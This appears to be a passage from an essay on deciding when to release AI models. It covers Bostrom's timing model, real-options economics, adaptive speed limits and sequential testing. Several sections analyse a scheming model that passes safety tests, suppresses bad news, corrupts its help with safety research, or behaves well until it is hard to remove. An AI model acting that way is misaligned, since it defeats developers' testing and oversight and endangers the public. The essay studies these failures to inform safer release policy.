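In the models so far, the developer knows the risk and only has to choose a date. In Bostrom's last model, the developer doesn't know the risk but can run tests. When an AGI-capable system first exists, its probability of causing a catastrophe is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the developer considers all seven equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk on the Phase 2 schedule, by the same proportion whatever the initial risk.

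The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a further 20 percent. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system that started at 50 percent risk has a 40 percent chance of failing the first test. The developer then updates the seven probabilities by Bayes' rule and decides whether to launch or wait. Bostrom finds the best policy by backward induction, using time steps of 0.05 years. The problem is a partially observed Markov decision process, a series of choices made by someone who cannot directly see the true state.

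He measures what the tests add by comparing this policy with the best single pause for a developer that starts with the same seven possibilities but runs no tests. The next table gives his results, with launch times measured from the start of Phase 2. "Progress" is the yearly reduction in risk during Phase 1 and during the five years after the windfall.

| Phase 1 | Progress | Launch, fixed pause | Average launch, with tests | Risk at launch, fixed pause | Risk at launch, with tests | Gain in expected utility |
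|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| None | 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 years | 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 years | 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
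| 20 years | 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 years | 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

The fixed-pause figures are easy to check. The seven levels average 50 percent, and 3.9 years of safety work in the first row multiplies that by 0.457, which gives 22.9 percent. (In the rows with a Phase 1, the figures fit only if the seven levels apply at the start of Phase 1, although Bostrom describes them as the levels at its end.)

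Tests increase expected utility in every row, as Good's theorem requires, but they don't always make the launch safer. They delay the average launch in four rows and bring it forward in the other four. In the second row, tests let the developer launch about two years earlier on average, at a slightly higher risk. Launch times also vary widely between systems within a row. In the first row, a system that started at 1 percent launches after 1.4 years on average, and one that started at 99 percent launches after 8.9 years.

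Bostrom attributes the small gains in utility partly to infrequent and not very sensitive tests. On the first-row schedule, the first two tests come after about two and seven months, the third after 1.7 years, and the fourth after six years. More frequent tests would increase the gains, provided that each gave the developer new information.

### A system that tries to pass

These results depend less on the seven levels than on the rule that connects them to the tests. In Bostrom's model, more dangerous systems fail the tests more often. He says the tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones, and a competent schemer would belong to the second group however dangerous it was.

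How much a passed test lowers the estimated risk depends heavily on whether the most dangerous systems ever fail. Suppose that a system on the first-row schedule passes its first two tests. By Bostrom's rule, the developer's average estimate of the starting risk falls from 50 to 21 percent. Safety work has meanwhile removed 36 percent of the starting risk, so the current estimate is about 13 percent. Suppose instead that systems at the three highest levels are schemers that always pass, while the other four behave as before. Two passes then raise the estimate of the starting risk slightly, to 52 percent, and the current estimate is 33 percent. Even a failure at the first test would lower the estimated starting risk, to about 39 percent, because only the less dangerous systems ever fail.

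A real schemer probably would not conceal itself perfectly, but even partial concealment limits what tests can achieve. The two-generation example used a 10 percent prior. If half of all possible schemers would produce the same test results as an honest model, the probability that a model schemes cannot fall below 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3 percent, however many tests it passes. That is just below the 6.5 percent threshold for releasing generation 2 with safeguards, but far above the 0.7 percent threshold for releasing it without them. More tests of the same kind could therefore never justify removing the safeguards.

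Bostrom's most general conclusion still holds after the change. A policy that depends on evidence is at least as good as a fixed date, provided that the developer knows a pass is only weak evidence of safety. A developer that trusted Bostrom's rule when the dangerous systems were concealing themselves would act on a risk of 13 percent instead of the correct 33 percent.

Bostrom's advice to launch early after a run of passes does not hold if the system may be scheming, and some of the gains in the table come from launching early. His case for a pause once the system exists holds only partly. He derives it from the windfall, so it doesn't depend on honest test results. However, part of the windfall comes from the system's help with safety research, and a schemer could withhold or corrupt that help. Researchers would also need a way to tell that the risk had really fallen by 20 percent, and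 Bostrom assumes they have one. Confinement and inspection of the system's internal workings depend less on its cooperation. How much of the windfall a developer can count on depends partly on how often models can recognise a test, which is an empirical question.

### Objections to counting only existing people

Most critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* attack its premise about whose interests matter. In a comment on the forum version, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. Another commenter called the premise sociopathic and argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent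 in present circumstances.

Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He argued that concern for one's children favours a later launch, while concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had set aside. When a commenter cited climate policy and nuclear waste as proof that governments care about future people, he answered that governments spend far more on the present population and often leave debts to the next generation.

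Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In his simplest model, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then be about as good as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The commenter who noticed this thought that almost everyone would reject the first launch, and that the second is worse because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant only to show when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. His later models include people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, but they still give no weight to whether humanity survives.

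The same commenter measured how much the premise matters. He or she programmed the basic timing formula and asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait for existing people alone is eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that extends the wait to about 11 years, by which time the risk at launch has fallen from 18.6 to about 6 percent. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table became at least four years, including those where he recommends launching immediately. The commenter called the method crude, and 10 percent is an arbitrary figure. It is still a small sacrifice for so large a change, and it suggests that the case for speed depends more on the ethical premise than on the discount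 rates and other refinements that Bostrom varies. (The exercise also uncovered an error in his basic table. For an initial risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

Some readers accepted the premise but argued that if researchers could slow ageing without superintelligence, people alive today could wait longer for it. Bostrom agrees, and shows that a steep fall in ordinary mortality lengthens the best pause, from 1.3 to 6.3 years in one scenario with an initial risk of 50 percent. He does not estimate how likely such a fall is, so his main results assume it does not happen.

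### Learning about harm through adoption

Economists have asked a similar question about technologies that cause harm while people use them. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2025) examines proposals to delay AI until its harms are better understood. He finds that if regulators learn from real-world adoption, faster adoption is generally better, because they can discover harms and respond to them sooner. The case for speed is stronger if society can reverse the adoption, but the speed-limit model of Koh and Sanguanmoo assumes that it cannot.

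Suppose, in the two-generation example, that the indicator arrives halfway through generation 1's period of use, and that the developer can then withdraw the model and avoid the remaining half of any loss. Releasing generation 1 with safeguards is then worthwhile as long as L is below about 55, compared with 39.9 when withdrawal was impossible. The developer loses some benefit by withdrawing a few honest models, but the reduction in losses from schemers outweighs this.

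Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study algorithms whose effects on third parties are highly uncertain. They find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing alone produces the best outcome for society. When testing is cheap, however, combining mandatory testing with liability for harm comes close, even if developers' liability is limited. If tests find a harm before adoption is widespread, the ability to reverse adoption later matters less. Liability makes developers bear more of the losses they cause.

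Both results apply best to harms that appear in proportion to use, such as biased decisions or faulty code. A scheming model would have a reason to behave well until it was difficult to remove, so wide adoption could produce a long record of good conduct while making removal harder.

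## The case for holding back while evidence comes in

If wide use makes a scheming model harder to remove, releasing one is at least partly irreversible. Economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s, mostly for land, pollution and factories. They found that someone who can wait and learn should take such a step only if its expected payoff is both positive and greater than the value of waiting. Those who would hold back AI development can make the same argument about releasing a model.

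### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in 1974 for a tract of land that someone can preserve or develop. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended it against a critic with a model of two periods. Development in the first period brings a known benefit B, and nobody can reverse it. In the second period it brings a gain G with probability p or a loss H with probability 1 − p. A decision maker who waits learns which it will be before choosing. The options are worth:

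- Develop now: B + pG − (1 − p)H
- Wait and learn: pG
- Wait without learning: pG − (1 − p)H or 0, whichever is larger

Suppose B is 2, G is 10, H is 20 and p is 0.8. Developing now is worth 2 + 8 − 4 = 6. Waiting is worth 8, because the decision maker will develop only after good news. Someone who didn't account for the news would value waiting at only 8 − 4 = 4, and would develop at once. The difference between the two values of waiting, 4, is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

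A critic of Fisher and Hanemann had found that quasi-option value could be negative. They replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative even when quasi-option value is not. If B were 5 instead of 2, developing now would be worth 9, while waiting would still be worth only 8. Irreversibility is a reason against taking a step, but a large enough immediate benefit can outweigh it.

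Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), which considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. The case for waiting therefore doesn't require a developer to be risk-averse.

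Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment in a 1994 book. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out a version in which a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. The factory costs 1,000 and the interest rate is 10 percent. A widget sells for 100 now, but the price will change once, next year, to either 150 or 50 with equal chances, and then stay fixed. Building now has an expected profit of 100. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of 295 in today's money. The usual test, whether the expected profit is above zero, would lead the firm to build at once and give up 195 in expected profit. Dixit and Pindyck compare the firm's position to holding a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, which is why economists speak of real options.

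Fisher argues that this option value and the one he introduced with Arrow are formally the same. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) had distinguished the environmental concept from one in the investment literature, and found that it can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole.

### Why only bad news counts

In the land example, the value of developing now and the value of waiting to learn both include pG, which cancels when we compare them. Developing now is therefore better only if B is larger than (1 − p)H. With the original figures, B is 2 and (1 − p)H is 4, so the decision maker should wait. This remains true if the possible gain, G, rises from 10 to 100, even though development then looks far more attractive.

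The economist Ben Bernanke found the general form of this result in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). His rule is that an investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. News that would confirm the decision doesn't affect the calculation. Bernanke notes that an investor may therefore be right to go ahead with a project that has a small positive present value and to defer one whose present value is enormous.

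Bernanke called this the bad news principle in the version he published in 1983. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why good news doesn't affect the choice between investing now and waiting. An investor who enters now and one who waits for good news both collect the profits that follow it, so the two differ only in what happens before then. The early investor earns any profits from the bad period, while the one who waits pays the entry cost later or never.

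For AI, the principle means that the benefits of a well-behaved model are no reason to release it today if they would be just as large after a pause. But a pause would often reduce them. If waiting reduced the gain of 100 in the land example by 5 percent, the cost of delay would rise from 2 to 6, and developing now would be better. Bostrom's case for only a brief pause depends on such a loss, because in his model people die while they wait.

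### A pause with nothing to learn

Waiting has option value only when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The OECD lists all three conditions, and Fisher writes that nothing would be gained by postponing without the opportunity to learn. Bernanke similarly concludes that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision to invest if it is unlikely to shrink soon. A developer that wants to pause because it knows too little to release a model therefore also needs to expect that it will know more by the end of the pause.

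Someone must also be able to act on the new knowledge. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, cites a warning by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal (2004) that a sequence of decisions isn't automatically a real option. The holder needs a credible right, a limit on what it can lose, and a meaningful decision to make later. An AI pause could fail to meet each of these conditions. A rival's release might remove the benefit the developer expected from releasing later. A pause without an end date sets no clear limit on what the developer could lose. And the developer might already have promised investors a spring release, which would leave it no real decision to make when the pause ends.

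In the two-generation example, a developer that pauses to study the problem and then releases generation 2 with safeguards on schedule has an expected payoff of −0.37, no matter how good the study was.

### The two-generation example with a study

In the example so far, a developer that paused generation 1 learned nothing. Suppose instead that the pause gives researchers time to finish a study of existing models, with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. The study provides slightly weaker evidence than the indicator from real use, which has a sensitivity of 0.6.

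A negative result has a probability of 0.86 and lowers the probability of scheming from 10 to 5.8 percent. This is just below the 6.5 percent threshold, so the developer releases generation 2 with safeguards. Honest models that pass add 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.567 to the expected value and schemers that pass subtract 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, so the pause is worth 0.067.

Releasing generation 1 with safeguards is still worth 0.797 − 0.02L, including the value of what the developer learns from it. That total now has to be more than 0.067 rather than 0, so the developer should release it only if L is below 36.5, down from 39.9. The next table varies the sensitivity of the study and keeps everything else the same.

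| Sensitivity of the study | Value of the pause | Release generation 1 if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 39.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 36.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 31.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.367 | 21.5 |

When the study is as informative as real use, the limit is 31.5, where the release has an expected payoff of zero before counting the value of the evidence. The developer then no longer has a reason to accept an early loss in order to learn. When the study is more informative than real use, the developer should turn down some releases that have a positive expected payoff even without the evidence. For example, with L at 25, releasing generation 1 with safeguards has an expected payoff of 0.13, or about 0.30 with the evidence included, but pausing is worth 0.37.

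These figures assume that the study requires the pause, perhaps because it needs the same staff or computers. If researchers could run it while generation 1 was in use, going ahead would provide both results. Two independent results are together worth 0.31, which would raise the limit on L to about 44. The argument that a pause gives researchers time is much weaker if the research would have happened anyway.

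In the example, pausing also means giving up generation 1 for good, which makes it less attractive. If the developer could instead release that model after a negative study, it could collect the indicator from the model's use before deciding on generation 2. With L at 35, this plan would be worth about 0.53 before subtracting any loss from the delay, compared with 0.10 for releasing generation 1 at once. Most of the gain comes from using the study twice, first for generation 1 and then, combined with the new indicator, for generation 2.

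### Learning from a small release

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning (learning by waiting), which happens whether or not anyone develops the land, from dependent learning (learning by doing), which comes only from developing it. They accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. For example, a company may have to drill offshore to find out whether an oil field is worth exploiting. But they think dependent learning is the less common kind in environmental policy. Researchers can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing the forest where it grows.

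Even when learning depends on development, they point out, the amount of development required matters. If a little reveals everything, the decision maker should develop that much and then stop to examine the evidence.

An AI developer could do this by giving a model to a tenth of its users. Suppose this cuts the benefits and losses from generation 1 to a tenth but provides evidence as good as a full release would. With safeguards, the small release would be worth 0.230 − 0.002L, and it would be better than pausing for the weaker study if L were below 81.5. But if having fewer users meant fewer chances to notice anything, and the sensitivity fell to 0.5, the small release would provide no more evidence than the study, and the limit on L would return to 31.5.

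Tewari's model of firms includes a similar middle option. A firm can deploy a system, wait, or pay for a pilot that teaches it how to use AI without committing it to deployment. More uncertainty about future technology makes both waiting and piloting more valuable, and a pilot is better than waiting only when the capability it builds is worth more than it costs.

The case for small releases is weaker if the model is a schemer. Having fewer users may not reduce the harm it could do, because one user with access to important systems may be enough. It may also have less reason to reveal itself while it has little to gain.

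### What a pause can lose for good

A pause also causes losses that can't be recovered. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the same conflict in climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before the evidence is complete. But a power company that installs expensive equipment to cut them can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be small, which is a reason to wait before requiring the equipment.

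In Pindyck's basic model, the harm from each unit of pollution drifts unpredictably, and society can pay a fixed sum once to end emissions. Without uncertainty, it should pay when the expected harm avoided equals the cost. With uncertainty, it should wait until the harm is higher by the factor γ/(γ − 1), where γ is the positive solution of

½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ − r = 0

Here r is the discount rate, α is the expected growth of the harm and σ is its volatility. If r is 4 percent, α is zero and σ is 20 percent a year, then γ is 2, and society should wait to restrict pollution until the harm is twice as large as the ordinary calculation requires. Waiting for evidence favours the polluter in this model because the restriction is the irreversible step. Anyone who uses real options to argue for an AI pause has to show that the release is harder to reverse than the pause.

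Economists who put both irreversibilities into one model found no general answer. In a 1992 model that Pindyck summarises, Charles Kolstad showed that faster learning is a reason to emit less now if pollution is permanent and controls have no sunk cost. Once the cost of controls is partly sunk, faster learning can be a reason to emit either less or more now. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analyses the tension between emitting too little today and investing too little in controls.

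Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, challenge the argument for caution more directly. Many economists believed Arrow, Fisher and Henry had shown that society should cut emissions more now if it expects to learn more later. In 1980 Larry Epstein showed that their analysis covered special cases, and gave one sufficient condition for the prospect of learning to justify more caution now and another for it to justify less. Ulph and Ulph found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither condition. They then added learning to an empirical climate model, and for most parameter values the prospect of better information made it best to cut emissions less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the older view holds more widely than economists had recognised, though not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

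The climate results don't transfer directly to AI. A government that emits too much in one decade can often make up for part of it by cutting more in the next, so acting late is a serious mistake but seldom an irreversible one. But if humans lose control of AI, later restraint can't make up for it. The general lesson still applies, because a developer that pauses may lose its lead, and with it some of the benefit of every later model.

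In the example, a small loss of this kind is enough to eliminate the value of pausing. If pausing generation 1 reduces the benefit of generation 2 by 10 percent, the value of the pause falls from 0.067 to 0.010. At 12 percent it is zero, because a negative result no longer justifies a release. With a better study, the pause would remain worthwhile at larger losses. If the study's sensitivity were 0.8, the pause would still be worth 0.31 after a 10 percent loss.

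### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Going ahead slowly is a third option besides going ahead and stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo study it in a model that includes both learning by doing and learning by waiting. They note that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024) covers only learning by waiting, while the work of Gans and of Guerreiro and colleagues covers only learning by doing.

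In the model, a technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Society gains from a larger scale if the technology is good and loses if it is bad. The firm chooses the scale and cannot reduce it later. It may know more than the regulator, and it is more eager than society to expand because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain. The two kinds of learning can interact. A side effect might appear only when the scale is large and enough time has passed, or a new finding might change how people interpret an old one.

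The regulator could tax the firm, cap the scale, or combine the two in complicated ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the cap is the scale the regulator would choose, given what it knows, if it controlled the technology itself. The firm pays no tax at or below the cap and may not exceed it. Favorable evidence raises the cap sooner, and unfavorable evidence can hold it where it is.

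Their first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately learns and however its interests differ from society's within the model. The easy part of the proof is that no rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by steering the technology itself, since the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The harder part is to show that under the cap, a firm with private information never does worse than that for society on average.

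In the earlier example, a developer that bore only a tenth of the loss from generation 2 released generation 2 whatever the indicator showed, and society's expected payoff was −1.73. Under a speed limit, the regulator would forbid the release after a positive result and allow it with safeguards after a negative one. Society's expected payoff would then be 0.167, the same as if society had made the choice itself.

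Suppose the developer also runs private tests. Under the cap, it will hold back only if these tests raise its estimate of the chance of scheming above 41 percent, because it bears so little of the loss. Society would want to hold back at anything above 6.5 percent, so it gains whenever the developer stops short of the cap. If the private tests raise the developer's estimate to only 20 percent, the developer still releases the model and society suffers an expected loss, but the regulator, which had not seen those tests, would have released it too.

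The firm may also stay below the cap to keep the option of stopping at a low level. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society values this option at least as much as the firm does.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its rule. It shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would serve it at least as well in every possible case and better in some. A rule can fail this test because the firm acts strategically to influence later policy, because the regulator has since ruled out the cases that justified the rule, or because carrying it out no longer serves the regulator's interests.

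Other rules can match the guarantee when judged from the start. For example, a regulator could keep the same cap but charge the firm less as it expands towards the cap. The regulator would later want to withdraw this discount, because without it the firm would stop earlier after private bad news. The speed limit contains nothing the regulator would want to withdraw, so it can work without a binding promise.

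Slower growth can also leave more time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a bad technology become good at some rate, which may fall as its scale grows. Both results still hold.

They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. They also say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Losing that learning counts against pausing in any model with learning by doing. The lack of harm so far is weaker evidence about the decision, because a gamble with a 10 percent chance of disaster usually ends well. People who take such a gamble can learn from the lack of harm only if the disaster would have been visible by now.

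### Evidence that the model can influence

All these models treat the technology as passive. Neither land nor a widget price can deliberately mislead the person making the decision. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model the firm behaves strategically, but the technology doesn't influence what anyone learns at a given scale and date. Their guarantee holds however the firm learns, but it assumes that the regulator understands its own evidence. If a scheming AI can produce the results that raise the cap, the speed limit only controls how fast it gains influence.

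The proof of the guarantee also assumes that a bad technology does more harm at every step up in scale. A schemer could be useful for a long time and turn harmful only when it had enough power, so society would gain from expanding a bad technology at first. The proof doesn't cover this case, and the firm might then stop short of the cap for reasons that no longer matched society's.

Concealment also weakens the argument for waiting. By Bernanke's rule, the gain from waiting comes entirely from the chance of bad news, which a schemer would suppress. If concealment made the study in the example miss only one in seven of the cases of scheming it would otherwise have detected, its sensitivity would fall below 0.43 and the pause would be worth nothing.

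A pause does have one advantage against a model that hides its scheming. If researchers keep the model fixed and don't train it on their results, it can't learn from their new methods. A test developed next year may then catch a model from this year that had learned to pass the old ones. Methods for inspecting a model's internal workings could also improve during the pause. Wider use, by contrast, provides mostly evidence of behaviour, which the model controls.

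That advantage applies to the models researchers already have, but the decision is about the next one, which may scheme even if they do not. If the chance that generation 2 is unrelated to the models in the study exceeds about 17 percent, a negative result no longer justifies releasing generation 2, even with safeguards. The threshold for the indicator from generation 1 was higher, at 35 percent, because that evidence was stronger. A study during a pause can make up for not testing the next model itself only by being more accurate, or by finding something about how scheming arises that holds across generations.

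## The case for fixing the rule before the evidence arrives

A developer must decide how much evidence is enough, whether it learns by building or by waiting. If it decides after seeing the evidence, it can always excuse a bad result or ask for another test. Supporters of precommitment want developers to bind themselves in advance to a stopping rule, which specifies whether to continue or stop for every possible set of evidence.

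AI companies already make simple promises of this kind. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Holden Karnofsky formalised them as "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place. Karnofsky argued that people can agree on such a promise even if they disagree about whether the danger is near. Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments a key part of developers' safety frameworks. Most of these commitments concern what a model can do. Scheming is harder to write into a rule because any indicator of it gives both false alarms and misses. The rule must therefore also specify how to combine results from several generations.

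### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald solved the basic problem during the Second World War, when factories used his method to check production quality. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, called it the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses, in this case that a developer's models scheme and that they don't. After each reading of the indicator, the tester adds the logarithm of that reading's likelihood ratio to a running total. The tester stops when the total reaches an upper or lower boundary, and otherwise takes another reading.

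The boundaries depend on the errors the tester will tolerate. Let α be the acceptable probability of declaring scheming when the models are honest, and β the acceptable probability of clearing them when they scheme. Then:

upper boundary = ln[(1 − β) / α]

lower boundary = ln[β / (1 − α)]

With α at 5 percent and β at 10 percent, the boundaries are ln 18 = 2.89 and ln 0.105 = −2.25. The running example's indicator has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, so a positive adds ln 6 = 1.79 and a negative subtracts 0.81. If the first two readings are positive, the total is 3.58 and the developer concludes that its models are scheming. If the first three are negative, the total is −2.43 and the developer clears them. Mixed readings take longer to reach a boundary. One negative followed by two positives gives 2.77, just short of the upper boundary, and after one positive the developer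 needs five negatives to clear its models.

Dividing the expected final total by the average change per reading gives an expected test length of about 3.6 generations if the models are honest and 3.2 if they scheme. These figures ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last reading carries the total past a boundary. Counting every possible path gives longer expected lengths of 4.1 and 4.3 generations. It also gives the true error rates, 2.4 and 8.7 percent, which are both below their limits.

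Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer readings on average than the sequential probability ratio test. A developer that wants an answer much sooner therefore has to find a better indicator, take several independent readings from each generation, or accept higher error rates.

### Stakes that rise while the test runs

Wald's boundaries stay fixed because each reading adds the same loss. But in a series of models, getting the next reading may require releasing a more capable model while the question is still open. After three generations, Wald's test would still not have classified 58 percent of schemers and 26 percent of honest developers' models.

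In the two-generation example, a release with safeguards, judged by itself, is worthwhile if L, the loss from a schemer without safeguards, is less than 3.5 times the odds that the models are honest. Each negative reading multiplies those odds by 2.25, so a longer clean record justifies release at a larger L.

| Negative readings, with no positives | Probability of scheming | Release with safeguards if L is below |
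|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 31.5 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 71 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 159 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 359 |

A clean record can therefore justify release indefinitely only if L grows by no more than a factor of 2.25 per generation. If L starts at 5 and rises tenfold each time, it reaches 500 in the third generation, when two negatives justify release only up to an L of 159. By the fourth generation, the models have passed Wald's test, but L is 5,000, and release would require a lower boundary of about −5.1, or seven negatives in a row. A rule for AI models therefore needs boundaries that widen as capability grows.

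The table also treats the readings as independent. But suppose that after a schemer passes the first test, each scheming successor passes with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.4. Each negative after the first then lowers the total by only 0.12, and the developer needs 14 negatives in a row to clear its models. If it wrongly treated the readings as independent, it would clear them after three. Three schemers in a row would have a 26 percent chance of all passing, compared with the 6 percent the developer expected.

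Wald's method can handle such dependence if the tester knows how strong it is and calculates each likelihood ratio given the earlier results. If half of all possible schemers always look honest, as in the earlier example, the total can't fall below ln 0.5 = −0.69, so a correctly calculated test never clears any model.

### Looking more than once

Wald's boundaries allow for repeated readings, but an ordinary significance test does not. Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when no effect exists. Five independent tests at that level have a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The indicator in the example has a higher false-alarm rate, so a developer that stopped at the first positive would stop 41 percent of honest series within five generations.

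Repeated looks at accumulating data share much of the same data, so they inflate the false-alarm rate less than independent tests would. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that the overall chance of a false alarm is 14 percent after five looks and 19 percent after ten. With unlimited looks it reaches 100 percent. Repeated checking is still common. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

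Doctors running a trial can't refuse to look at the results before it ends, because some patients may be receiving the worse treatment. Pocock surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

Pocock's solution was a group-sequential design, which fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and requires stronger evidence at each. With five looks, a result must be significant at the 1.58 percent level instead of 5 percent. Pocock applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, the difference between them was significant at the usual 5 percent level but not at the stricter one, so he called it interesting but inconclusive.

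Later designs spread the strictness differently across the looks at the data. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares the three best known for a trial with five evenly spaced looks.

| Design | Level required at the first four looks | Level required at the last |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Peto | 0.1% | 5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | Very strict at first, then easier | About 4% |

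Alpha spending is more flexible. The investigators state beforehand how much of the 5 percent they will have used by the time they have a given share of the planned data. They can then look after 53 percent of the data rather than exactly half and still keep the error rate within 5 percent. A Brazilian stroke trial used this method and stopped after 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, because its result had crossed the boundary for success set for that point.

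A model developer also doesn't know how many generations it will build or how much evidence it will have in total. Anytime-valid methods need neither number. Ramdas and colleagues explain them through a betting game. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the chance that the sceptic's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, whenever and for whatever reason the game stops.

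In the running example, the sceptic's bet against honesty multiplies the money by 6 after a positive reading and by 0.44 after a negative one. If the models are honest, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 1, so the bet is fair. Two positives at the start bring the money to 36, past the limit of 20 for a 5 percent error rate. A separate bet against scheming multiplies the money by 2.25 after each negative. Three negatives bring it to 11.4, past the limit of 10 for a 10 percent error rate. In both cases, the developer reaches the same decision as it would with Wald's test. It can also add or drop a generation at any time.

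This freedom may require more data, as Ramdas and colleagues acknowledge, and the guarantee still depends on the assumed error rates. If every model is honest but sets off the indicator 20 percent of the time instead of the assumed 10, the sceptic's money still grows by an average of 56 percent per reading.

Statisticians have begun to apply these methods to AI. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that gives the same prompts to a baseline model and a later one, scores both sets of answers, and bets that the scores differ by more than a set tolerance. Such a test could show a developer that an old result no longer applies to its new model, at least where the change shows in behaviour.

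Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, let an auditor choose each test case based on earlier answers, and sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 cases. They run two bets at once, one against the claim that the system has no serious weak spot and one against the claim that the auditor's strategy will find one. If the second bet succeeds, the system has passed that audit. They prove that passing certifies the system as a whole only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak spot that exists, which an auditor could not easily promise when testing a competent schemer.

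### Does the stopping rule change the evidence?

Many Bayesians think their analyses don't need these corrections. Suppose one developer planned to take exactly three readings, and another planned to continue until its first positive. Both get two negatives and then a positive. The likelihood ratio is 0.44 × 0.44 × 6, or about 1.19, and the probability of scheming rises from 10 to 11.6 percent for both. The calculation doesn't depend on what either developer would have done after other results.

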